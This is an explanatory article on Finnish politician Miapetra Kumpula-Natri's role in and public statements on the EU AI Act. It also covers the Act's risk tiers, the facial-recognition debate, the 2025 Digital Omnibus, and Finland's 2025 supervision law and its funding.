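# Miapetra Kumpula-Natri's public statements on the EU AI Act and AI regulation

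## Who Kumpula-Natri is and what the AI Act does

Miapetra Kumpula-Natri is a Finnish Social Democrat and engineer who sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024. She spent much of her second term on laws about data and artificial intelligence, including the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. Other members led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Kumpula-Natri represented her political group in one committee's opinion on the draft, spoke about it in the chamber, and came back to the subject after she returned to Finnish politics.

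### Career

Kumpula-Natri comes from Vaasa, on Finland's west coast. According to *Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI*, a 2024 conference biography from Les Rencontres Économiques, she worked as an adviser to the prime minister, then spent 11 years in the Finnish Parliament and chaired its Grand Committee, which forms that parliament's position on EU proposals. She later joined the centre-left S&D group in the European Parliament and sat on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE).

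Her biggest jobs there concerned data. She was Parliament's rapporteur on the European strategy for data, the Commission's 2020 plan for a single market in data. A rapporteur prepares Parliament's position on a text. A shadow rapporteur represents a political group on the same file (Euronews, 2024). She also negotiated for S&D on the Data Governance Act, which sets rules for sharing data through neutral go-betweens, and on the Data Act, which covers, among other things, who may use data from connected products.

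Her first formal role on AI came in September 2020, when Parliament's new Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) elected her first vice-chair. According to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, the committee had 33 members and was to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy, from jobs and education to health, defence and energy. Its chair was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who later co-led the work on the AI Act. AIDA produced a report rather than legislation. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, drafted the report, and Parliament adopted it as a non-binding resolution in May 2022. In the resolution, Parliament warned that the EU had fallen behind in the race for technological leadership and that others, some of them undemocratic, might set the standards.

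Kumpula-Natri signed some of the proposed changes to Voss's draft. In the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), for instance, she and four other S&D members proposed new wording for a paragraph on supervising the coming AI laws consistently across the EU.

Sources give two dates for Kumpula-Natri's return to Helsinki, one in 2023 and one in 2024. She won a seat in the Finnish Parliament in the April 2023 national election, and her official page there, *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, lists her as a member from that month. But she stayed in Brussels, and Helena Marttila held the seat for her until 16 July 2024. In September 2024 Kumpula-Natri became second vice-chair of the Grand Committee and joined the Economic Affairs Committee, which in 2025 took the lead on Finland's national law to supplement the AI Act.

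She has since given up the seat for a job in industry. In June 2026 Technology Industries of Finland's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri appointed Director responsible for EU and trade policy and exports* announced that she would start on 1 October. In *Vapautuspyyntö edustajantoimesta* (2026), her letter asking Parliament to release her from 30 September, Kumpula-Natri wrote that the federation's 1,800 member companies have 335,000 employees and account for more than half of Finland's exports. The Speaker's Council unanimously agreed to her request on 2 September, as Demokraatti reported in *Halla-aho* (2026). She made her statements about the AI Act up to the summer of 2026 as an elected Social Democrat, but from October she also has an employer with a direct interest in how the EU regulates technology.

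### Her part in the AI Act

Two conference biographies describe her role differently. MyData's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, from 2022, describes her as representing her group in "the world's first AI Act" and does not mention a committee. OpenForum Europe's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri* describes her more specifically as her group's representative in the ITRE committee's opinion on the Act.

*Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, on Parltrack, a site that compiles Parliament's public data, lists her as shadow rapporteur for the ITRE opinion of 14 June 2022, along with 113 amendments in that committee and one plenary speech. The internal market and civil liberties committees were jointly responsible for the Act. The European Parliament's minutes of the plenary vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), name Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache as those committees'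 rapporteurs. Benifei, an Italian member of S&D, was therefore the group's lead negotiator on the whole law, rather than Kumpula-Natri.

In its *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), the European Parliament's industry committee (ITRE) asks the two committees responsible for the AI Act to take its amendments into account. Such opinions are advisory, but ITRE's had more weight than usual on matters within its field because it was an "associated committee". The rapporteur was Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian from the centre-right EPP group. She wanted a definition of AI in line with international ones and more help for start-ups and small firms, especially through regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which companies can test AI systems with guidance from authorities). The committee backed the text by 61 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell's opinion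 report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). Given that margin, the opinion is a cross-party compromise and a poor guide to what any single member thought.

The amendments come closer to Kumpula-Natri's own views, but they also need to be read with care. Two of the 113 rewrite the same introductory paragraph in different ways, which suggests that she signed texts written by more than one person. Two passages in her amendments, on protecting scientific research and on designing AI to use less energy, appear almost word for word in the finished opinion. Part of the energy passage also appears in Maydell's explanation of her own draft, so it is unclear who wrote it first. The overlap does show that the S&D shadow rapporteur and the EPP rapporteur wanted some of the same things.

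### Four levels of risk, and a separate track for models

The AI Act follows a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Commission usually explains this approach as four levels of risk.

| Level | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Social scoring: rating people by their behaviour or character so that they suffer unjustified treatment |
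| High risk | Strict requirements before and after sale | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | A duty to be open about the AI | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | No new duties, only voluntary codes | A spam filter |

Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or if its purpose is listed in the Act's third annex. *Tekoälyasetuksen tilannekatsaus* (Hauptmann, 2024), a Finnish ministry briefing, gives examples from that list, including systems that decide who gets into a school or a job and systems that judge a person's creditworthiness. The company behind a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make sure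 that a human can oversee the system, and show that it meets the requirements before putting it on the market. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's outright bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

All four levels depend on what a system is for. This works well for single-purpose tools but badly for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because one company may build a model into a spam filter and another may build the same model into hiring software. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council therefore added separate rules for the companies that provide such models. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for the firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some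 of these requirements. The Act classifies the most powerful models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Their providers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

### From proposal to law

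Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each settle on a position before negotiating a common text and formally adopting it. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, though each still needs some national law to name supervisors and set penalties.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council agreed its position in December 2022. In Parliament, the two responsible committees finished their report in May 2023, after receiving opinions from ITRE and others. The full chamber debated it on 13 June and voted on 14 June. According to the European Parliament minutes, members approved the amendments and then, at Tudorache's request, sent the file back to committee so that talks with the Council could begin. Press reports sometimes wrongly treat this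 vote as the passing of the Act. The talks between Parliament and the Council, which also include the Commission, are called trilogues. A timeline from the European Parliament (2023) lists meetings in June, July, September and October.

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council did so in May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks after Kumpula-Natri gave up her seat in the European Parliament.

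The AI Act's rules took effect in stages after it entered into force. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk requirements came last. When Wille Rydman, Finland's minister of economic affairs, presented the national legislation in May 2025, he told members that supervision of high-risk systems would start in stages in 2026 and 2027 (Finnish Parliament, *Punkt i protokollet PR 50/2025 rd*, 2025), but that timetable later changed.

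### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as part of a wider programme to make the EU more competitive and its rules less burdensome. The main change was to delay the high-risk requirements, because the technical standards and official guidance meant to help companies meet them were not ready.

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), members wanted fixed dates for the postponed rules so that companies could plan, some flexibility for firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, and lighter obligations for products already covered by sectoral law. The dates were 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own high-risk list and 2 August 2028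 for AI inside products covered by other safety laws. Most of the package loosened the Act, but members also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which produce fake nude images of real people.

The EU institutions reached a provisional agreement on the omnibus amendments in May 2026. By the summer, Finnish industry was treating them as part of the law. *EU:n tekoälyasetus* (2026), a guide from Kumpula-Natri's future employer, Teknologiateollisuus, presents the regulation with the amendments already included. It is dated 3 August, the day after most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply. On that reading, the four risk levels remain, and at the end of 2026 the original bans and the general-purpose rules apply, while a company selling hiring software still has about a year before it must meet the high-risk requirements.

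Kumpula-Natri's remarks refer to the AI Act at different stages. In 2021 and 2022 she was talking about a proposal, in June 2023 about Parliament's version of it, and in May 2025 about a law in force whose heaviest duties did not yet apply. She never spoke in the European Parliament about the current text, because it did not exist while she was there.

### The record of her statements

Her few public statements on AI are scattered across speeches in the European Parliament, articles, conference remarks, and speeches in the Finnish Parliament.

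The plenary speeches are the firmest part, since Parliament publishes them verbatim and with dates. There are not many. Parltrack's *64 Plenary speeches of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI* covers the term that began in 2019, and only three of the debates on the list have AI in their title:

- May 2021, on the digital single market and the use of AI for European consumers
- May 2022, on artificial intelligence in a digital age, the AIDA report
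- June 2023, on the Artificial Intelligence Act

Energy and trade take up far more of the list, but she had a formal connection to each of the three AI debates. Parltrack's *11 Shadow opinions of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI* shows that she had been shadow rapporteur for the trade committee's opinion on the file discussed in the first debate. The second concerned the work of a committee she had helped to lead, and the third a law on which she had been a shadow rapporteur. Parltrack has no plenary speech from her on the AI Act after June 2023, and therefore none on the compromise reached in the trilogues, although she was still a member when Parliament approved it.

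Articles and conference remarks can fill some of the gaps, though event reports may paraphrase or shorten what a speaker said. The European Parliament prints speeches in their original language, and the Finnish Parliament works in Finnish and Swedish, so some of her statements reach English readers only in translation. Her fullest later speech on the Act, given to the Finnish Parliament on 14 May 2025, is in Finnish. In it she said she had managed to take part in making the regulation while in Brussels, a more careful description of her role than the one in the 2022 biography.

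## Her case for rules: risk, rights and generative AI

Kumpula-Natri called for rules on data before the Commission proposed a law on AI. In a 2020 article for Social Europe, an online politics magazine, she began by discussing trust. People "avoid, resist or even fear developments they do not fully understand", she wrote, so someone had to explain AI to them first.

She also worried that AI, because it learns from real-life data, could adopt existing biases and make them more apparent. She therefore wanted a more diverse group of people to write and use the software. She noted that the shortage of women in the industry was not a new topic even when she graduated as an engineer in the 1990s.

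Her main example was Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and a partner company, which aimed to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns. By the time she wrote, more than 430,000 people from over 160 countries had taken it. Women made up a majority of participants in the Nordic countries and over 40% elsewhere. She said the number of women applying to study computer science at Helsinki rose by 80% after the course had been running for a while, though the timing alone does not show that the course caused the rise. A more mixed group of programmers can still train a system on skewed records, so education and recruitment are only a partial answer, and she wanted law as well.

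The law she had in mind in 2020 was mostly about data. She wrote that data use could not be an "unregulated vacuum" and that Europeans should set the rules of their own market instead of accepting what others dictate. The article does not list forbidden uses or levels of risk.

### What she signed in 2022

Kumpula-Natri spoke in Parliament's AI debates of May 2021 and May 2022. Parltrack lists only the titles of those speeches, which show her interest in the subject but not what she argued. The first debate preceded the European Parliament's *Digital future of Europe* (2021), a resolution on removing barriers in the digital single market and improving the use of AI for consumers. The second was on the AIDA report, which she had already backed in committee on 22 March 2022. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2022) lists her among the 25 members in favour, along with Voss,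 Maydell and Benifei. The chamber later adopted the report by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022). Because the report had such broad support, her vote for it tells us little about her own reasoning.

The 113 amendments to the AI Act under her name, dated 31 March 2022, show more fully what she was prepared to support. At least some were joint work, since Parltrack also lists the one on AI literacy under Adriana Maldonado López, a Spanish member of her group.

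The most ambitious proposals concern people subject to AI decisions. A proposed Article 29b, as reproduced on Parltrack, would have required an organisation to assess a high-risk system before using it. The assessment would have had to cover the system's purpose, where and for how long it would run, its possible effects on fundamental rights, marginalised groups and the environment, and the steps for dealing with any foreseeable harm. An organisation that went ahead with the system would have had to publish the results.

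Another amendment would have let anyone significantly affected by an AI-assisted decision ask for an explanation. The explanation would have had to cover the logic of the decision, the personal data that most influenced it, and the category the system had put the person in. Other new articles would have let people claim compensation from the organisation that used the system and complain to a national authority, which would have had six months to respond.

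Some of what her amendments proposed became law in a narrower form. The final Act requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It gives people a right to complain and, for many high-risk systems, a right to an explanation, but no right to compensation. Other members also wanted the impact assessment, and Benifei listed it among Parliament's main additions in 2023, so it cannot be credited to her amendments alone.

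The amendments she signed on risk partly followed the standard approach and partly departed from it. One keeps the Commission's principle that duties should match the intensity and scope of the risk, but would have let member states add their own rules on transparency and human oversight. Another would have directed a company unsure of its system's category to treat it as high-risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A third called for codes of conduct "mandatory for the development, deployment and use of all AI systems", which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that imposes no new duties for a spam filter. She may have wanted a minimum standard for all systems, or she may have co-signed a colleague's stronger text.

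The amendment on AI literacy is the closest to her 2020 article. It would have had the Commission, member states and companies promote AI skills among "citizens of all ages, including women and girls". Article 4 of the Act is narrower. According to the European Parliament's March 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus, it obliges providers and deployers to ensure that their own staff are AI-literate. The omnibus reopened that duty for revision.

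### The speech of 13 June 2023

Her speech on the AI Act is about 200 words long. "Societies are built on rules", she told the chamber, listing their purposes as safety, health, democracy, the rule of law, privacy and the environment. She thought Parliament had improved a good proposal. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), she then named three practices that she or Parliament did not want: predictive policing, scoring citizens, and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.

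The law's treatment of all three changed between 2021 and 2024, as did its treatment of live facial recognition, which she did not mention.

| Practice | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will commit a crime | High-risk use | Ban, covering individuals and groups | Ban where the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits |
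| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities and those acting for them | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to tell people; high-risk for police and border use | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions |

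Predictive policing software uses past data to estimate who is likely to offend, or where. In the same debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked whether a computer should pick out future criminals by their address, their sports club and their parents' jobs. Kumpula-Natri objected to a system deciding "that you most probably are a criminal". The final law bans this kind of prediction about individuals, but only if it is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

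On social scoring, the transcript has her praising "the EPP position" for extending the ban to private entities. She probably said "EP" (European Parliament), since Parliament's text did extend the ban, while the EPP's disputed amendments that week were about facial recognition. The transcript has other slips, including "treaties" where she must have meant "treats". The Commission's introductory paragraph on the subject, which Parltrack shows with another member's changes, refers to scoring by public authorities or on their behalf. Kumpula-Natri had already raised scoring by private companies in 2022, when she warned in an amendment of "unjust/unnecessary social scoring" of workers by digital labour platforms.

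Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or a voice. She asked whether members wanted it at their children's school or at work, and answered, "Parliament don't". In 2022 she had amended the paragraph that requires companies to tell people when such a system is analysing them. None of her 113 amendments would have banned emotion recognition, predictive policing or live facial recognition. This is weak evidence that she changed her mind, because the industry committee was not the natural place to debate those bans, but it leaves the 2023 speech as the only evidence that she supported them.

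The final law prohibits all three practices in the settings she named, though it is narrower than Parliament's text on two of them. It left out Parliament's ban on emotion recognition by police and at borders, but she had not mentioned those uses.

Other members attacked the bans from both sides. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, compared AI to a hammer, which nobody bans because someone might hit a finger. The analogy works against banning a technology, but less well against the bans Kumpula-Natri was defending, which covered particular uses. Kateřina Konečná of The Left thought Parliament's text too weak because it allowed employers to monitor workers with AI without their consent and did not treat every use of AI in hiring as high-risk. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) supported the bans but criticised missed chances to strengthen the text.

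Kumpula-Natri ended by saying that she had spent the previous week in Washington, where she most often heard that the Americans were lagging behind the EU. She called herself "a strong believer of the Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to shape laws and company conduct elsewhere. The comments she heard in Washington show interest in the EU's law, but they don't show that the US is copying it.

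She connected this influence to the definition of AI. The Commission had defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques. One of her 2022 amendments replaced this with a "machine-based system" that produces outputs with some autonomy, and another asked the Commission to follow the work of the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. Parliament's 2023 text followed the OECD's definition, and the final law's is close to it. A shared definition makes the rules easier for other countries to adopt, because they do not have to argue first about what the rules cover.

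### The dispute over live facial recognition

The sharpest argument that day was over cameras that identify passers-by in public places. The EPP had long opposed a complete ban on live identification, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*, and it tabled amendments to restore some exceptions. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left were on the other side.

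Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, wanted exceptions for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and catching serious criminals. He said 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours, so police need every tool immediately. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish EPP member who later became the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, supported the Act's risk levels and its ban on mass surveillance. But she wanted police to be able to use live facial recognition, with a court's approval, when people's lives or health were in serious danger.

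Petar Vitanov, speaking for S&D, said the amendments would make the bans meaningless. He argued that people who want to hide from such systems find a way, and innocent people suffer from the errors. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, criticized the court approval itself. He said courts have thousands of people on wanted lists at any time, so an exception for wanted people could justify scanning crowds permanently. This was the strongest point against Virkkunen's version, because a judge can limit whom the police are looking for, but the cameras still have to check everyone who passes. The EPP's best answer was a narrow order for one emergency, and its member Pilar del Castillo Vera asked for a time limit as well as a judge's approval.

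Views within the groups varied somewhat. Rob Rooken, from the conservative ECR group, opposed live identification because he thought exceptions would keep growing. Charanzová, from Renew, said AI could help fight terrorism.

Parliament kept the ban and adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*). *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) explained that the text allowed people to be identified from recordings only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's approval. Nikolett Aszódi of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised Parliament for going further than the Commission, whose proposal had left a range of exceptions.

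Negotiators restored the exceptions in the trilogues. Under the final law, police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They may do so only in member states that have chosen to allow it, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The final law is closer to Virkkunen's position than to Vitanov's. Parliament approved the whole law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the vote-tracking site HowTheyVote.

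Kumpula-Natri's speech did not address any of this. Vitanov spoke for S&D, so his words are evidence of the group's position but do not establish hers. Her opposition to predictive policing does not establish it either, because many members wanted to ban predictive policing but still allow a camera search for a kidnapped child.

### Generative AI and general-purpose models

In June 2023 she mentioned generative AI briefly, saying it was good that the law covered it. The Commission's proposal had no rules specifically for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Parliament added rules for what it called foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

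Under Parliament's text, every provider of such a model would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before selling it. Providers would also have had to check their training data, test the model, limit its energy use, document it for the companies building on it, and register it in an EU database. The text further required providers of generative models to tell people that content came from AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, described the approach as quality standards instead of a ban or a high-risk label.

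In the final law, only providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, whereas Parliament had wanted every provider to deal with foreseeable risks. The final law also dropped the specific duty to build in safeguards against illegal output. Generative systems must mark their output so that machines can detect it, an idea that Benifei and Commissioner Thierry Breton had raised in the debate.

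Kumpula-Natri's phrase commits her to including generative AI in the law, but not to Parliament's duties for every model or the later two-tier scheme.

Her earlier amendments go further. Eight months before ChatGPT appeared, she signed an amendment that would have added an Article 28a on "general-purpose AI systems". Another of her amendments defined this category with examples such as question answering, translation, and audio or video generation. Under Article 28a, a company that used such a system for a high-risk purpose would have counted as its provider, with a provider's duties. The original developer would have had to make the system transparent and open to audit, so that companies building on it could follow the law, and to disclose its limits and its possible risks to rights, the environment and society. The article would have applied equally to open-source software, which makes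 it stricter than the final Act on that point.

The proposed Article 28a was still modest compared with what followed. It did not cover copyright and would not have required developers to reduce the risks they disclosed. Its main purpose was to pass information down the supply chain, and the final law keeps that part in its documentation duties.

Some speakers in the 2023 debate raised much larger dangers. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, cited a 2022 survey in which, she said, half of AI researchers gave a 10% probability that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with those odds. Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat, though he went on to argue that the law should focus on how people intend to use AI. Benifei preferred to talk about risks that already exist. Extinction played no part in Kumpula-Natri's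 case for the Act, though her speech was too short for the omission to show that she dismissed the danger.

### The same argument in 2025

On 12 May 2025 Kumpula-Natri chaired a session of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. She attended as vice-president of the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights body separate from the EU. EuroDIG Wiki's *Working Together for a Human-Centred Digital Future* (2025) includes a machine-made transcript that is rough but clear enough on the main points.

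She said she was not afraid of regulating, because in more than 20 years as a legislator she had never known a sector to ask for it. AI does not fit that claim neatly. In the 2023 debate, Tudorache had described technology giants as afraid of their own products, and an Italian member, Alessandro Panza, had cited Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as voices of caution. Her point is stronger if she meant that sectors do not ask for particular duties, since people can call for caution without accepting those.

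She also said that what is illegal offline should not be legal online. This is a good reason to enforce existing rights against AI companies, but it doesn't justify every rule in the Act. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in schools, but no general law stops a teacher from guessing a pupil's mood. The ban needs a different justification, such as the unreliability of the software or the effect of constant monitoring on children.

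She gave her fullest answer when Jörn Erbguth, a data protection consultant in the audience, doubted that lawmakers could legislate ahead of a technology. She replied that they easily could, because the Act "doesn't regulate the technology, it only regulates the use cases". She compared AI to medicines, saying that nobody would want a pharmacy to sell drugs without assurance that they were safe, even if checks might hold back innovation. Digital Watch's *Opening Plenary* (2025), an automated summary, presents a neater version of this comparison as a direct quotation, but the transcript confirms only the substance, not the wording.

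Her description fits the Commission's original proposal and most of the final Act. It also fits her own Article 28a, which was meant to help companies comply when they used a general system for a high-risk purpose. But it leaves out the rules for general-purpose models, which apply before anyone has chosen a use. The strictest of them depend on how capable a model is. Another participant had just asked what lawmakers would do about general or superintelligent AI, where rules about uses help least. Kumpula-Natri did not address that question.

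At the same session, Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament, challenged the Brussels effect. She said that technology companies follow the AI Act in Europe but throw good behaviour "out of the window" in African countries without a similar law. In her closing remarks, Kumpula-Natri emphasised cooperation through international standards that one country can copy from another and through the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which countries outside Europe can also join.

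## Her answer to the charge that regulation holds back innovation

Kumpula-Natri made no speech in the European Parliament on the final AI Act, so her account of it begins in Helsinki. The Finnish Parliament could not change the law, but it could decide who would supervise it and how much money they would have. Most of what she said about regulation and growth from then on was about those two decisions.

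### A question about sandboxes

The Finnish Parliament (Eduskunta) debated AI for about an hour on 17 September 2024, two months after Kumpula-Natri took up her seat there. Her party colleague Timo Harakka initiated the debate. The official record, Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 86/2024 rd* (2024), contains one short contribution from her.

She recalled that when she was an engineering student in the early 1990s, companies and associations were still making strategic decisions about whether to have a website. Wondering whether to use AI seemed to her just as pointless. She said that how to use it well was a big question, but that the EU now had a framework to build on. By her count the framework was seven months old, and she asked the government whether ministers had decided which authority would handle the sandboxes, since companies could start experimenting once they knew.

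Lulu Ranne, the transport and communications minister, did not answer Kumpula-Natri's question. Ranne expected the national legislation to go out for comment in October and listed AI trials already under way, but she named no sandbox authority. The Act was mainly the economy ministry's responsibility, and Ranne said she would have liked to say more about that ministry's field.

The charge that Europe regulates too much came up in the same hour. Sinuhe Wallinheimo, from the centre-right National Coalition, said India's finance minister had asked the week before why the EU was shooting itself in the foot over AI. He thought the EU was probably regulating AI too heavily and wanted it to review the Act again with competitiveness in mind. His party colleague Aleksi Jäntti cited an estimate that AI could give Finland annual growth of 0.7% to 3.6%, depending on policy, and feared that uncertainty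 about how to interpret the law would stop companies from using AI. Speaking from the government's side of the chamber, he asked for common guidance, which is close to what Kumpula-Natri would argue for eight months later.

### The speech of May 2025

By 14 May 2025 the government had a bill to name supervisors and set penalties. Kumpula-Natri was the first to speak after Wille Rydman, the minister who presented it. According to the Finnish Parliament record, she said her most important message was that Finland needed a leap in growth from new technology. She said Europe had gone a long time without a leap like those that came with electricity and automation, and that AI was a chance for another.

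In the speech, she dealt only briefly with whether to regulate at all. She said she was already tired of that discussion, because good regulation and successful administration could move development forward. Protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights was "not needless regulation", she said. She did not support her claim about development with an example of a rule that had increased the use of a technology.

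Most of the speech was about administration. The Act requires authorities to advise small and medium-sized companies, and she expected a separate bill on sandboxes in the autumn. She was alarmed by a decision she had found online, in which the government's economic policy committee ruled out money for extra administrative work arising from EU law. She called this completely senseless and said that if nobody paid for the advice or for handling companies' notifications, everything the Act required would get stuck in the administration. She closed by saying that if resources fell badly short, the result would be AI that nobody adopted, and that this would limit growth, "not regulation itself".

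A small company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, might be unsure which documents the supervisory authority will accept. If the authority answers quickly, the company goes ahead, but if it has no staff to answer, the company waits or drops the product. Two countries with identical rules could therefore end up with very different amounts of AI in use.

But "not regulation itself" goes further than this. The company needs the advice only because the Act exists, so the problems caused by a shortage of advisers are partly due to regulation. Even when good advice removes its doubts, the company still has to meet every requirement. Two days earlier, at EuroDIG, Kumpula-Natri had herself accepted that safety checks might hold back innovation. Her claim is more convincing as advice to a national parliament, because the Act applied in Finland whatever members thought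 of it, but they controlled the budget of the Finnish authorities.

Her one request beyond the bill was that Finland start working out how public authorities could use AI in real-time decision-making. Finnish officials are personally responsible in law for their official acts, and it is not obvious who is responsible for a decision made by software. She therefore asked for constitutional analysis alongside the technical work, and said it would take longer than one government's term. Rydman replied only that the state administration was already adopting AI and preparing further measures.

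### The case against her

Rydman presented the bill without much enthusiasm for the EU law behind it. He told members that it could make it harder for companies to put AI systems on the market, but that a clear and predictable legal position could also help them compete. In his closing speech, he said that China develops AI with little regard for ethical rules, while the United States has made a fairly conscious choice to let companies innovate and regulate afterwards if problems appear. He worried that the EU might regulate itself out of AI development altogether. He said the Finnish bill contained only what EU law required.

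If he is right, better funding in Helsinki does little good. A company choosing where to build a product compares Europe with places where it has fewer duties and so needs no advice. Quick answers from a Finnish authority would make it easier to comply in Finland than in other member states, but companies would still have fewer duties in the United States.

Jaana Strandman, from Rydman's Finns Party, said the cost of compliance could discourage companies from bringing innovative systems to market or starting new businesses. Anne Rintamäki, from the same party, mentioned a study for the economy ministry that described high penalties as a threat and bureaucracy as an obstacle. She also helped the other side's case by saying that if Europeans do not build AI systems, others will, perhaps under looser rules, and the products will reach the world market anyway.

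Mikko Polvinen, another Finns Party member, said Finland and Europe had two years to catch up. He warned against building a heavier supervisory system in Finland than the regulation requires, and against letting market surveillance turn into "innovation surveillance". His warning is awkward for Kumpula-Natri because the authorities she wanted to fund inspect and penalise companies as well as advise them, so extra money could go to either enforcement or advice. She stressed advice to small companies but did not propose reserving any of the money for it.

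None of these members asked the chamber to reject the bill, and Polvinen called it necessary. The governing parties also disagreed among themselves. Juha Hänninen of the National Coalition said the law did not restrict innovation but steered it in a responsible direction. Oras Tynkkynen, a Green, thought the right balance was unusually hard to find with AI and said it was too early to know whether the EU and Finland had found it.

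Rydman said in the debate that the bill would divide supervision among ten authorities. Strandman said the authorities estimated their combined costs at about €5 million a year once everything was running, plus about €2 million to get started. Rydman described these estimates as very uncertain. He told Kumpula-Natri that the authorities would manage with their existing resources for now, but that later stages might well need more. He did not dispute that supervision would cost money, but disagreed with her about when to fund it.

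### Finland's supervision law and its funding

The EU deadline for naming supervisors was 2 August 2025. The government had sent its bill to Parliament only on 8 May, too late for the spring session, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the deadline.

According to Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp* (2025), the Economic Affairs Committee's report on the bill, the Constitutional Law Committee had found the section on penalties too complicated to be precise enough. Companies could not tell, for example, what the maximum penalties were. The Economic Affairs Committee rewrote the section. It also gave all decisions on penalty payments to a single board, whereas the government had wanted individual authorities to decide on those up to €100,000. This bears on Kumpula-Natri's argument about good regulation, because more advisers would have helped companies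 cope with the original section, but the section itself needed better drafting.

The final law, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 162/2025 vp* (2025), has eight supervisors instead of ten, largely because an administrative reform merged some agencies. The data protection ombudsman enforces the bans and supervises most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and education. The Finnish Transport and Communications Agency, Traficom, enforces most of the transparency duties and coordinates the other supervisors. The medicines agency supervises companies that make medical devices, and the Financial Supervisory Authority supervises insurers. The penalty board includes officials from nearly all of these bodies, and if its vote is tied, the company gets the milder outcome.

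Several experts told the committee that the divided model would use existing knowledge of each sector and avoid overloading any one agency, while others called it expensive and administratively burdensome. The model makes coordination more important for a small company, since a product that spans two fields may have two supervisors.

The committee's majority and Kumpula-Natri agreed more about funding than the vote suggests. The majority reported that the future supervisors considered extra resources essential, and it endorsed the view that the cost should count as an investment in Finnish AI capability. But it accepted the government's plan to pay for the first phase by reallocating existing money. It preferred to reassess the need once the authorities had some experience, alongside the reports on resources that the Act requires every two years.

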